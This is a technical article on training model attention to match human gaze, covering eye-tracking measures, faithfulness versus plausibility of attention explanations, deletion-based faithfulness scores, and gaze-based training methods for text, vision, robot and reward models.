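# Training Model Attention on Human Gaze: Does It Make Explanations Faithful or Only Plausible?

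## Gaze, attention weights, and faithful versus plausible explanations

Gaze supervision trains a neural network to give the most weight to the parts of its input that people looked at. In *Sequence classification with human attention*, Barrett, Bingel and colleagues (2018) trained a text classifier for tasks such as detecting abusive tweets. At intervals during training, they also penalized the network when its weights on the words of a sentence differed from the time readers had spent on those words. In a tweet they used as an example, the ordinary network gave the most weight to one or two unbroken stretches of text, including stop words, while the gaze-trained network favored phrases such as "double standards". The gaze-trained network's weights look like those of an attentive reader, but they may not show how the network chose the label, because a network could put its weights where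 a reader would look and still base the label on something else in the sentence.

### From eye movements to a gaze map

A reader's eyes rest briefly on one spot (a fixation) and then jump to another (a saccade). Hollenstein, Rotsztejn and colleagues (2018) described a widely used collection of eye recordings in *ZuCo, a simultaneous EEG and eye-tracking resource for natural sentence reading*. They sampled the eye positions of twelve people 500 times a second with an infrared camera. Software identified saccades by the eye's speed and acceleration and treated the time between them as fixations. The team then matched each fixation to the word under it and dropped fixations shorter than 100 milliseconds, which are unlikely to reflect reading.

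Such a record gives several measures. First fixation duration is the length of the first stop on a word. Gaze duration adds up all the stops before the eye first moves off the word. Total reading time also counts every later return. *OneStop* (Berzak, Malmaud and colleagues, 2025) recorded 360 native speakers of English. In ordinary reading, a single fixation lasted about 192 milliseconds on average, and total time on a word came to about 307 milliseconds if the reader stopped on it. Readers skipped 36 percent of words entirely.

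Those times depend on much besides relevance. In the OneStop data, each extra letter added about 13 milliseconds to the total time on a word, and each extra bit of surprisal (a measure of how unexpected a word is given the words before it) added about 7. Readers therefore look longer at a long or surprising word whether or not it bears on the label a classifier must predict.

One person's record is noisy, so researchers pool several. Barrett and colleagues took the mean length of the fixations on each word, averaged it over all readers of the text, and rescaled the results so that the lowest value in a corpus became 0 and the highest 1. In *Evaluating Webcam-based Gaze Data as an Alternative for Human Rationale Annotations*, Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2024) divided each person's total reading time on a word by that person's time on the whole text, then averaged these shares across people.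 Suppose one reader spends 400 of 4,000 milliseconds on a word and a slower reader spends 600 of 12,000. Their shares are 0.10 and 0.05, so the word's value in the gaze map is 0.075. Pooling the raw milliseconds first would give 1,000 out of 16,000, or 0.0625, because it gives the slower reader more weight.

Images have no words to assign fixations to. *BubbleView* (Kim, Bylinskii and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual substitute, which is to plot every viewer's fixations as points and then apply a bell-shaped blur with a standard deviation of one degree of visual angle. That width roughly accounts for the eye's small central zone of sharp vision and for tracker error. After scaling, the value at each spot estimates how likely people are to look there.

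### Webcams, mice and highlighters

Laboratory eye trackers are precise. The average calibration error in OneStop was 0.24 degrees, about seven-tenths of the width of a letter. But the trackers are expensive and each participant has to come to the lab, so many experiments use a cheaper human cue.

Webcam tracking estimates gaze from ordinary video of the eyes. It records the same behavior as a laboratory tracker but with more error, and its quality depends on the camera, the light and the position of the face. In the webcam recordings that Brandl and colleagues analyzed in 2024, the software's median accuracy score during calibration was 24 percent for the English readers, 35 percent for the Spanish and 42 percent for the German. However, members of the same team had earlier compared webcam and laboratory recordings and found correlations above 0.5 for most texts.

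Mouse-tracked unblurring records where people point the mouse instead of where they look. In BubbleView, participants see a blurred image and click to reveal small circles of it at full sharpness. Kim and colleagues found that the clicks approximate fixations well on several kinds of image, but choosing where to click is slower than moving the eyes, and each click is a conscious decision.

The best-known maps of this type come from *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (Das, Agrawal and colleagues, 2016), which collected them for nearly 60,000 image-question pairs. Participants rubbed a blurred image with the mouse to sharpen it. In the version of the interface that worked best, they knew the correct answer and were told to sharpen only as much as someone else would need to answer. A second group, seeing only the partly sharpened images, answered 78.7 percent of questions correctly,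 against 80.0 percent for people who saw the originals, so the maps capture enough to answer with. *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position* (2025) points out that people sometimes sharpen regions unrelated to the question, which adds some noise to the maps. Das and colleagues say that theirs is not an eye-tracking study, and because participants knew the answer and were uncovering evidence for someone else, their task was closer to pointing than to looking.

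To give a rationale, annotators explicitly mark the words or regions that support a label, as they did for all seven datasets in the *ERASER* benchmark (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019). The instructions affect what they mark. In one dataset, on whether one sentence follows from another, annotators had to highlight at least one word in each sentence if the two contradicted each other, but could highlight words only in the second if the pair was neutral. Many rationales also contain only enough evidence to support the label and leave the rest unmarked.

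Because of these differences, results with mouse-tracked maps or rationales may or may not carry over to gaze. A network trained on rationales learns from people's judgments about evidence, while one trained on eye-tracking learns from a by-product of reading that depends partly on word length.

### Attention weights and other maps of a model

On the model's side, the thing that gaze supervision most often reshapes is the attention weight. A network that reads text first turns the word at each position i into a list of numbers, the vector hᵢ. To classify the whole sentence it needs a single vector s, and attention builds one as a weighted sum:

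s = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + aₙhₙ

The network computes new attention weights a₁ to aₙ for every input, and they add up to 1. If the third word has a weight of 0.6, the network multiplies the third vector by 0.6 before adding it to the sum. People naturally color the words by their weights and call the result a map of what mattered.

In Barrett and colleagues' network, as in most, however, the vector hᵢ already contains information about the neighboring words, because the network processes the sentence in both directions before applying attention. Suppose that in the review "not a good film", "good" receives a weight of 0.6 and "not" receives 0.1. The network may still correctly classify the review as negative, since the vector at "good" can contain information about "not". The attention map would then highlight "good" as the reason for a negative classification. Researchers dispute whether attention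 weights explain predictions at all for reasons like this.

Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, repeat the operation in many layers, with several sets of weights ("heads") in each, so there is more than one way to draw a map:

- Raw attention is the weights of one layer as they stand, usually averaged over its heads.
- Attention rollout follows the weights back through the layers to the input words. It multiplies the weights along each path and adds up the paths.
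- Attention flow treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the most that could flow from a late layer back to each input word. A single path with weights 0.5 and 0.2 counts for 0.10 in rollout and for 0.2, its narrowest pipe, in flow.
- Gradient saliency ignores the weights. It takes the derivative of the output with respect to each input part, that is, how much the prediction would shift under a very small change to that part.

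Abnar and Zuidema (2020) introduced rollout and flow in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* and compared them with raw attention. They trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. As an independent measure of importance, they replaced each word in turn with a blank token and recorded the change in the prediction. Raw attention in the last layer had a rank correlation of only 0.29 with that measure, compared with 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. The differences were much smaller on a pretrained model that judged the sentiment of film reviews, where they used gradients as the measure of importance and all three correlations in the last layer lay between 0.09 and 0.14.

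The choice of attention measure also affects how closely a model appears to match human gaze. Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2022), in *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?*, compared the language model BERT with eye-tracking records from twelve readers. Raw attention from the last layer correlated weakly with the gaze maps or not at all, while attention flow from the same model correlated with them almost as well as a purpose-built simulation of human reading did.

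### Faithful, plausible, interpretable

The standard terms come from Jacovi and Goldberg's (2020) opinion paper, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, which calls an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind a model's prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. An attention map is plausible if it agrees with what people think the evidence is.

An explanation can be plausible or faithful without being both. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a text generator that learns from human-written explanations and then produces similar ones for a model's decisions. These explanations are plausible but not guaranteed to be faithful. Conversely, if a review classifier has learned to rely on the director's name, a faithful map would highlight the name, and a reader would think the map was broken. Jacovi and Goldberg consider plausible but unfaithful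 explanations more dangerous. They describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the accompanying explanation shows how the model reached it.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue in one of their guidelines that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. For similar reasons, they say, people cannot supply training data for faithfulness. A gaze map contains information about readers but none about the model, so by this argument, training an attention map to match it is training for plausibility.

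That does not settle the matter, because gaze supervision changes the model as well as its attention map. A network trained to put weight on the words readers dwell on may come to rely on those words, in which case its map would become plausible and stay faithful. *VISFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022), which used human annotations of important image regions, states that a match between a model's explanation and a human one is evidence of similar reasoning only if the model's explanation is faithful. Researchers therefore need to check faithfulness separately, with a method that does not use the human map.

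Authors call both faithful and plausible explanations "interpretable", often without saying which they mean. The word can also have a third sense, that an explanation is useful to the person reading it. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would soon learn to distrust predictions that came with highlighted punctuation, and would make better decisions, even though the highlighting would not show how the model reached its predictions.

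Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tie faithfulness to one kind of usefulness in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. Their score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. If an observer predicts the model correctly 70 percent of the time without the explanation and 79 percent with it, the explanation delivers 9 of the possible 30 percentage points, for a score of 0.30. Scores ran from 0.11 to 0.37 across 18 large language models that explained their own answers. The observers were other language models and the explanations were sentences, so we can't apply these scores to maps or human readers. The punctuation trick would still score poorly on this test, because it helps a user know when to doubt the model but not predict how it would answer a slightly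 different question.

Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simplifies the model and will be wrong about some inputs, so it is more useful to ask how faithful a map is for a given model and task.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Measuring the degree of faithfulness usually means deleting things. DeYoung and colleagues set out two scores that have become common. Write m(x) for the model's confidence in its predicted label when it sees the full input x, and r for the words that the map ranks highest. Then:

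comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

If the highlighted words drove the prediction, removing them should lower the model's confidence a lot, so high comprehensiveness is good. Keeping only those words should barely lower it, so low sufficiency is good, despite the name. Computing either score requires a definite set of words, but an attention map gives every word some weight. DeYoung and colleagues therefore take the top k words, where k is the average length of the human rationales in the dataset. In a variant, they average the scores over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of words.

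Suppose a gaze-trained classifier classifies a review as negative with confidence 0.90, and its attention map ranks "dull" and "plot" highest. Removing those two words lowers the confidence to 0.85, so comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. Keeping only those two words lowers it to 0.55, so sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35. The small drop after removal could occur because the review repeats its complaint elsewhere, but then the two words alone should have kept the confidence close to 0.90. Most of the confidence came from the rest of the review, so the map explains this prediction poorly even if it matches the readers' gaze perfectly.

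Critics object to deletion tests partly because a sentence with words removed is unlike anything the model saw in training. Even so, the tests can rank maps quite differently from how people rank them. DeYoung and colleagues scored attention, gradient and LIME maps from the same model on film reviews with marked rationales. LIME fits a simple model to the network's answers on many altered copies of the input. Agreement scores run from 0 to 1, and the deletion scores are the averaged variant.

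| Source of the map | Agreement with rationales (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random scores | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention agreed best with the human annotators but had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three methods. LIME agreed with them barely more than random scores did, yet it did best on both deletion scores. Across the whole benchmark, attention had the best agreement on five of the seven datasets and the lowest comprehensiveness on all seven. On the other two datasets, which concern fact-checking and inference between sentences, LIME had both the best agreement and the highest comprehensiveness.

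## How gaze is turned into a training signal

A neural network learns by adjusting its parameters to lower a loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. Most gaze supervision adds a term to the loss that grows as the network's attention weights move away from a gaze map. Other methods build predicted gaze into the network, constrain its gradients, or change the examples it trains on. Some of the resulting models still need gaze when they are in use. The methods differ in how much of the network the gaze signal can change.

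### A penalty on attention weights

Barrett and colleagues used a simple penalty. For each word t they took the network's attention weight aₜ and the readers' gaze value gₜ, squared the difference, and added up the squares:

L = L_task + λ Σₜ (aₜ − gₜ)²

L_task is the squared error between the network's output and the label, and λ sets how much the gaze term counts. For each task, λ was set to the value that worked best on development data, out of those tried from 0.2 to 1.

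No eye movements had been recorded for the tweets and learner essays to be classified, so the two loss terms, label error and the gap between attention and gaze, never apply to the same sentence. Before each training batch, the program makes a weighted random choice between two sources. If it draws labeled task sentences, the network trains on label error alone. If it draws from a separate eye-tracking corpus, made up of 20 newspaper articles and 700 sentences from ZuCo, the network still outputs a label but trains only on the gap between attention and gaze.

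Suppose the eye-tracking corpus contains the sentence "The service was dreadful". To keep the arithmetic simple, the gaze values here are shares that add up to 1, as attention weights do. (Barrett and colleagues scaled gaze over a whole corpus, so their values for one sentence need not add up to 1.)

| Word | Gaze g | Attention a | a − g | (a − g)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
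| service | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| was | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| dreadful | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.30 | 0.09 |

The squares add up to 0.18, so with λ = 0.5 the sentence adds 0.09 to the loss. The derivative of the penalty with respect to each weight is 2λ(a − g), which is 0.30 for "service" and −0.30 for "dreadful", so the next adjustment moves weight from "service" to "dreadful". If the coin flip then selects a labeled tweet whose correct output is 1, and the network outputs 0.7, the loss is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, with no gaze term.

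The gaze term trains the network to put weight on the kinds of words that people look at longer when reading news articles and short sentences. The network then applies the same pattern to tweets. The gaze term contains no information about abusive language or grammatical errors. At test time, the network needs only text.

In a transformer, researchers must first decide which of the many attention weights to compare with gaze. Salamatian, Abaskohi and colleagues (2025), in *ChartGaze*, recorded 32 students with a laboratory eye tracker as they answered yes-or-no questions about charts. They then fine-tuned vision-language models, which take an image and a text and produce text, on the same kind of question. For each patch of the image, they averaged the attention from all the words of the text, over all heads and over the first several layers. They chose early layers because image and text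 information seem to combine there. Their loss is

L = L_LM + (1/N) Σᵢ wᵢ (gᵢ − aᵢ)², with wᵢ = 1/(1.1 − gᵢ)

where L_LM is the usual loss for predicting the next word and N is the number of positions in the map. The weight wᵢ is 10 where gaze is at its maximum of 1 and about 0.91 where it is 0, so an error at the most-viewed spot costs eleven times as much as an equal error at a spot nobody looked at. Since the penalty applies to an average, individual heads can still differ widely from the gaze map as long as they balance out.

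Pani and Yang (2025), in *Gaze-VLM*, worked with video from head-mounted cameras, where a single gaze point may fall in the middle of a saccade. They combined the gaze points from about 200 milliseconds, shifted them to allow for movement in the picture, and discarded points on objects that had since disappeared from view. They also inserted an extra attention block between the part of the model that encodes images and the part that writes text. Their penalty compares that block's weights with gaze using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions:

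L = L_CE + λ Σᵢ aᵢ ln(aᵢ / gᵢ)

L_CE is the loss on the written description, and the program sums the gaze term over all video frames. A λ of 100 worked better than 0 or 1,000. This value isn't comparable to Barrett and colleagues' λ because the two losses are on different scales.

The divergence is not symmetrical. Pani and Yang's version mainly penalizes attention to places people ignored, and penalizes the model only lightly for skipping places people looked at. If a model puts 0.30 of its attention on a patch that received 0.01 of the gaze, that patch alone adds 0.30 × ln 30 = 1.02 to the sum. If people divided their gaze equally between two patches and the model puts all its attention on one, the whole divergence is only ln 2, or 0.69. Swapping a and g in the formula would make that divergence infinite.

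Researchers have since applied the same kind of penalty to robot policies, networks that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. *GazeAct* (2026) compares the policy's attention with the gaze of the people who operated the robot during the demonstrations. *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) instead uses heatmaps from a gaze-prediction network, without eye tracking on the robot's tasks. Both policies run without gaze data after training.

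### Predicted gaze inside the attention score

Because recorded gaze is scarce, Sood, Tannert and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Natural Language Processing Tasks with Human Gaze-Guided Neural Attention*, trained a second network to predict it. The predictor takes a sentence and gives each word i a share uᵢ of the reading time. They attached it to two other networks, one that paraphrases questions and one that shortens sentences. In the paraphrasing network, the predicted share multiplies the score from which the attention weight is computed:

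scoreᵢ = uᵢ × (dᵀ W hᵢ)

aᵢ = exp(scoreᵢ) / Σₖ exp(scoreₖ)

Here hᵢ is the vector for input word i, d is the current state of the part of the model that writes the paraphrase, and W is a learned matrix. The term in brackets is the ordinary attention score.

If an input has two words, each with an ordinary score of 2, and their predicted gaze shares are 0.8 and 0.2, the scores become 1.6 and 0.4. The attention weights are then 0.77 and 0.23 instead of 0.50 each. If both ordinary scores were −2, the weights would be 0.23 and 0.77, and the word with less predicted gaze would get more attention. The formula scales the network's own scores by predicted gaze but doesn't make the attention weights follow it.

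Sood and colleagues trained the predictor in stages, starting with artificial data from a simulation of reading called E-Z Reader. Reichle, Pollatsek and Rayner (2012), in *Using E-Z Reader to Simulate Eye Movements in Nonreading Tasks*, describe it as a family of models in which a reader attends to one word at a time and identifies it in two stages. An early "familiarity check" ends when the reader is about to recognize the word, and its completion starts the preparation of the next eye movement. The later stage, lexical access, retrieves the meaning, and its completion shifts attention to the next word. With the parameter values in the 2012 paper, the familiarity check takes on average

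t₁ = 104 − 3.5 ln(frequency) − 39 × predictability

milliseconds. Frequency is the number of occurrences per million words of print, and predictability is the proportion of people who guess the word when they see only the sentence up to it. Sometimes the simulated reader guesses the word outright, with a probability equal to its predictability, and then t₁ is zero. Lexical access takes 0.34 times the value of the formula in either case.

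A word that nobody can guess therefore takes about 104 + 35 = 139 milliseconds to identify if it occurs once per million words, and about 107 milliseconds if it occurs 1,000 times per million. The simulation draws the actual times at random around these averages and adds the time needed to program and carry out an eye movement. It also occasionally sends the eyes back when the reader fails to fit a word into the sentence. Neither stage of word identification depends on what the reader wants to find out.

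Sood and colleagues ran E-Z Reader on about 300,000 news articles to produce more than 10 million sentences with simulated fixations. After training the predictor on these sentences, they fine-tuned it on recordings of people reading short passages and a novel. In one corpus, fine-tuning raised the correlation between the predictor's average values for each part of speech and those of real readers from −0.68 to 0.99.

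Finally, they trained the predictor together with the paraphrasing or shortening network. The task error then changes the predictor as well, and no term in the loss keeps its output close to human gaze. In one example, the predicted gaze narrowed over 11 passes through the data until it settled on "travel", which the correct paraphrase replaces with "visit". The final values of u are therefore partly predicted gaze and partly ordinary learned attention. At test time the predictor processes each new sentence, so the system needs no eye tracker.

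### A penalty on gradients

Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, put the penalty on gradients instead of attention weights. They worked on visual question answering, where a network answers questions about an image but often relies on the question alone, for example answering "yellow" whenever someone asks about the color of bananas. Selvaraju and colleagues argued that training the attention weights would not fix this, since the layers after attention can still ignore the image. For the human cue, they used mouse-tracked maps from Das and colleagues' collection, which covered about 6 percent of their questions.

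Their network divides an image into regions that probably contain objects. Each region gets a human importance score, which compares the average map value inside the region with the average outside. If these are 0.6 and 0.2, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. The network's own importance score for region r is a form of gradient saliency, a sum of derivatives:

αᵣ = Σᵢ ∂o/∂Pᵢʳ

where o is the network's score for the correct answer and Pᵢʳ is the i-th number in the vector that represents the region. Selvaraju and colleagues used the correct answer even where the network got it wrong, because no human map exists for a wrong answer.

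Human scores lie between 0 and 1, while the derivatives can take any value, so the loss compares only the order of the regions. It finds every pair (r, r′) that the network ranks the opposite way from people and adds up the differences:

L = Σ |αᵣ − αᵣ′| + λ L_task

In this formula, λ multiplies the task loss, not the human term, and is set to 10 for question answering. The same calculation would work for words. Suppose the derivatives for "The service was dreadful" are 0, 1.2, 0.1 and 0.4, and the gaze shares are those in the table above. "Dreadful" has the largest gaze share and "service" the second largest, but the network's derivatives put them in the opposite order. All other pairs agree, so the ranking term is 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8. Once the derivative for "dreadful" exceeds the one for "service", the term falls to zero, however small the difference.

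Since α is already a derivative, training has to compute second derivatives, which makes each step more complicated than with an attention penalty. But the human cue can change every layer that affects how the answer depends on the image. Selvaraju and colleagues also applied the same ranking loss to the attention weights, which brought no gain on a test designed to detect guessing from the question. Neither version needs a human map at test time.

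### Extra training images and gaze as an input

Gaze can also select the training examples. In *Human Attention in Fine-grained Classification*, Rong, Xu and colleagues (2021) collected eye-tracking data on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species and named the dataset CUB-GHA. Five people, none of them bird experts, viewed each photograph. They first studied two similar species side by side, then saw a photograph of one of them for three seconds and had to say which species it was. Because they were looking for differences between two species, their gaze was much more closely tied to the classification task than the gaze of people reading newspapers.

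Rong and colleagues' gaze augmentation training slides windows of several sizes over each gaze map and keeps the nine with the most gaze. It cuts the corresponding pieces out of the photograph and adds them to the training set under the same species label. The loss stays the same, and the trained classifier needs only the photograph.

Using close-ups of the regions people looked at raised accuracy from 85.58 to 88.00 percent, but most of the gain did not depend on people. When Rong and colleagues instead used close-ups of the regions an ordinary classifier relied on, according to its saliency maps, accuracy reached 87.68 percent with one type of map and 87.73 with another.

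Gaze did better in another of their experiments. They kept only the top 5 percent of pixels in every image, ranked by gaze or by saliency maps, and trained new classifiers on what remained. Classifiers trained on the pixels people looked at most reached 81 percent accuracy, against roughly 70 percent for those trained on the top saliency pixels. So people had looked at informative parts of the birds, but the original classifier may have relied on different parts. In one photograph, people looked at white feathers on a black wing, while the classifier's saliency map highlighted the yellow head.

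Rong and colleagues also built a network with two branches. One takes the photograph, and the other takes the photograph multiplied by its gaze map, which darkens areas nobody looked at. The network joins the vectors from both branches before classifying. It reached 86.99 percent accuracy, but it requires a gaze map for every new photograph.

Beckmann and Risse (2026), in *FixationFormer*, keep the order and timing of fixations, which a gaze map discards. Their model classifies chest X-rays using the recorded eye movements of radiologists. It turns each fixation into a vector, or token:

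token = PE(start time) + L_D × duration + L_C × (x, y)

PE is the standard transformer encoding of position in a sequence, and L_D and L_C are learned matrices that convert the duration and the screen coordinates into vectors of the same length. The image patches then attend to the fixation tokens, which adds information about the radiologist's viewing to each patch's representation. In a second version, the fixation tokens also attend to the patches. No loss term compares attention with gaze. By contrast, Beckmann and Risse cite two earlier medical imaging studies that penalized the squared difference between a gaze map and a class activation map, which shows how strongly each area of the image supports a class. Those studies used convolutional networks, which usually have no attention weights to penalize.

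On a dataset with three equally common diagnoses, the version with one-way attention reached 84.1 percent accuracy, compared with 81.5 percent for the image alone. A version that received only the fixations, without the image, reached 60 percent, where guessing would give 33 percent. The eye movements evidently contain information about the diagnosis, perhaps because radiologists look differently once they have found something. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the radiologist's opinion rather than from better analysis of the image. A hospital would also need a radiologist to view each X-ray before the model could classify it.

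Predicted gaze can replace recorded gaze as an input. The robot policy in *Gaze Prompts* (2026) receives camera images with a crosshair drawn at the predicted gaze point. It succeeded in 72 percent of 50 attempts at one task, but in only 58 percent when the researchers removed the crosshair at test time. That is seven more failures, which is only modest evidence that the policy had come to rely on the crosshair. A policy trained with an attention penalty, which never had a crosshair, succeeded in 60 percent.

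### Gaze in reward models

Gaze has also reached the training of chatbots, through the reward model. This is a network that scores a chatbot's responses, and developers train it to give the higher score to the response people prefer. The usual loss for a pair of responses is

L = −ln σ(r₊ − r₋)

where r₊ is the score of the preferred response, r₋ is the score of the rejected one, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*, build on an earlier system called GazeReward, which leaves this loss unchanged. In GazeReward, a separate network predicts reading measures for each token of the text. The system converts the predictions into vectors, and either adds them to the vectors for the text or places them alongside as an extra sequence. No one's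 eyes are on the text at any point, but the gaze predictor has to run on every response the model scores.

Lee and colleagues changed how the reading times enter the model. Readers take in some text on either side of the word they fixate, and more on the right than on the left in English. The new version therefore spreads the predicted reading time of token j over each nearby token i, using the weight

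k = exp(−(i − j)² / 2σ²)

Here σ is a width, unrelated to the function in the loss, and it takes separate values for tokens to the left and right. The program rescales the weights so that the total reading time stays the same. Training adjusts both widths to predict preferences better. In the best-performing setup, they averaged 0.80 on the left and 3.47 on the right. With those values, the next token on the right gets 96 percent as much of the reading time as the fixated token, and the next token on the left gets 46 percent.

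In that setup, accuracy at predicting people's preferences rose from 69.2 to 74.8 percent. The comparison model already received gaze features, so the gain came from spreading those features out and does not measure what gaze adds to text alone. The learned widths varied a lot between training runs, and in one of the four setups the left and right widths were nearly equal.

### Gaze as a guide for written reasoning

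Many current vision-language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Sarch, Campbell and colleagues (2026) used gaze to shape that text in *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze*. They recorded 7,109 trials in which people read charts, counted objects or searched for something in an image. For each trial, they gave a large model the image, the question and the fixation coordinates, but not the correct answer. The model wrote a series of reasoning steps, each with the image location it refers to. They sampled 25 attempts per trial and discarded those with wrong answers, contradictions or repetition.

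A smaller model learned to reproduce the remaining texts from the image and question alone. It then went through reinforcement learning, in which 95 percent of the reward depended on a correct answer and 5 percent on the format. That stage did not use gaze data, and the finished model does not require it.

Sarch and colleagues varied how strictly the written steps had to follow the fixations. In one version, the large model had to write a step for every fixation. In another, it could skip fixations and add its own locations, and this looser version produced more accurate models. People's fixations include checks, repeat visits and dead ends, which a model may not need to copy. The study measures human likeness by comparing fixations with the coordinates in the written steps, not with the model's attention weights, so a model could score well even if its internal attention looked nothing like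 a gaze map.

### What each method constrains

| Method | What the human cue directly constrains | Gaze at test time |
|---|---|---|
| Attention penalty (Barrett and colleagues; Salamatian and colleagues; Pani and Yang) | Attention weights | None |
| Predicted gaze in the attention score (Sood and colleagues) | The scale of the attention scores, until joint training alters it | Predicted |
| Gradient penalty (Selvaraju and colleagues, with mouse-tracked maps) | The order of the gradients | None |
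| Extra image pieces (Rong and colleagues) | Training data | None |
| Gaze as an input (Beckmann and Risse; Lee and colleagues) | Input data, in training and in use | Recorded or predicted |
| Written reasoning steps (Sarch and colleagues) | Training data | None |

An attention penalty can adjust only the parts of a network that help compute the attention weights. In Barrett and colleagues' classifier, those are the layers that encode the words and the small component that scores them. Two further layers turn the weighted sum s into a label. The derivative of the gaze term with respect to their parameters is zero, so they learn from the labels alone. The same holds for every layer above the early ones that Salamatian and colleagues averaged, and for the part of Pani and Yang's models that writes text.

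The gradient penalty reaches the later layers, because the derivative of an answer's score depends on everything between the image regions and the answer. But it constrains only the order of the regions' influence on the score, and only for very small changes to the regions. When gaze shapes the training data instead, all the parameters can change, but no term in the loss ties any weight or gradient to where people looked. A bird classifier trained on close-ups of wings can use any feature in the close-up that predicts the species, including the background at its edge.

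## Comparisons of gaze with marked evidence and with model maps

Gaze supervision assumes that people look at the evidence for the decision a model has to make. Researchers have checked this by recording gaze on texts in which other people had already marked the evidence. They have also compared gaze with the maps of models trained without gaze data. Those comparisons show how closely such maps already resemble gaze, and whether the maps that resemble it are also the faithful ones.

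### Gaze and marked answers

In their 2024 webcam study, Brandl and colleagues showed participants a question and then a paragraph that contained the answer. The question stayed on the screen, so participants were reading to find the answer. The recordings cover 126 readers of English, 51 of Spanish and 19 of German. Annotators had earlier marked the answer in each paragraph, and the researchers used those words as the rationale. In English, the answers averaged 2.6 words and the paragraphs 97.

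The researchers then used the area under the ROC curve to measure how well gaze picks out the marked answer words. This is the chance that a randomly chosen answer word has a higher gaze value than a randomly chosen other word in the paragraph. Guessing gives 0.5, and a gaze map that ranks every answer word above every other word gives 1. The averages were about 0.6 for English and Spanish and 0.7 for German. At 0.6, roughly 38 of the 94 other words in a typical English paragraph draw more gaze than an average answer word. Gaze contains some information about where the answer is, but a model that learned to copy these maps would put much of its weight on other words.

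Camera error explains part of the shortfall. Most of the English readers were crowdworkers using their own webcams. When 19 unpaid collaborators read some of the same texts, the median rose to between 0.77 and 0.81, and their average calibration score was 43 percent instead of 24. Even in a room with fixed lighting and a single laptop, the calibration score averaged 54 percent for people without glasses and 20 percent for people with them.

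Other causes would remain even with a better camera. Gaze located answers less well the later they came in the paragraph. Brandl and colleagues suspect that people stop reading once they have found the answer, so when it is near the end, they have already spent time on everything before it. The longer people spent on a text, the more likely they were to get the answer wrong, with correlations from −0.23 in English to −0.54 in German. Long looks can therefore indicate difficulty as well as importance.

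Gaze also depends on the length, rarity and predictability of words, because a reader has to recognize a word before knowing whether it matters. Mouratidi and Poesio (2025), in *Comparing Eye-gaze and Transformer Attention Mechanisms in Reading Tasks*, note that some of these effects, including the effect of rarity, disappear when people search for a particular word, and that reading then becomes more like looking for an object in a picture. But someone searching for a date still has to check every number in the paragraph, including the wrong ones.

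The marked answers are also an imperfect standard. For a question asking who founded a company, the annotators marked only the name, but a reader also needs the verb beside it to know that the person named is the founder. Some of the gaze counted as a miss was therefore probably on real evidence.

Brandl and colleagues also tested whether gaze could replace rationales for evaluating explanation methods. They fine-tuned four multilingual transformers in each of the three languages and ranked five kinds of map by agreement with gaze, then by agreement with rationales. The two rankings correlated significantly in 9 of the 12 model-language pairs, with coefficients from 0.52 to 0.97. First-layer attention tended to do better against gaze than against rationales.

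One of the five methods was layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the output score and divides it among the units of each earlier layer until it reaches the input words. LRP maps located the marked answers with scores from about 0.67 to 0.96, often far better than gaze did, while most attention maps scored below 0.65. But the comparison favors LRP. These models answer by selecting a span of the text, and the researchers kept only questions where the selected span largely matched the marked answer. A map that shows which words the model selected is therefore almost certain to overlap with that answer.

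### Text models without gaze training

Brandl and colleagues (2022) compared models with laboratory eye-tracking from twelve people. The participants read 400 sentences from film reviews to judge their sentiment, and 407 sentences from Wikipedia to decide whether they stated a given relation, such as where someone was born. The table gives rank correlations with total reading time over all words. Word rarity comes from frequency counts in a large collection of British English. The two shallow networks are small classifiers that the researchers trained from scratch on each task and explained with LRP.

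| Source of the word scores | Sentiment | Relations |
|---|---|---|
| Word rarity | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| E-Z Reader simulation | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| BERT, attention flow | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Shallow self-attention network, LRP | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Shallow convolutional network, LRP | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| BERT, raw last-layer attention | 0.14 | 0.11 |

On the film reviews, a list of word frequencies matched gaze as well as anything else did. The list doesn't indicate whether a word is positive or negative, and its scores would be the same for any other task. BERT's attention flow resembled gaze about as well before fine-tuning on the task as afterward, when the correlations were 0.62 and 0.56. On 48 sentences that people read both normally and while looking for a relation, the flow correlated more strongly with normal reading (0.69) than with the search (0.62). Its resemblance to gaze seems to reflect reading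 in general more than the particular decision being made.

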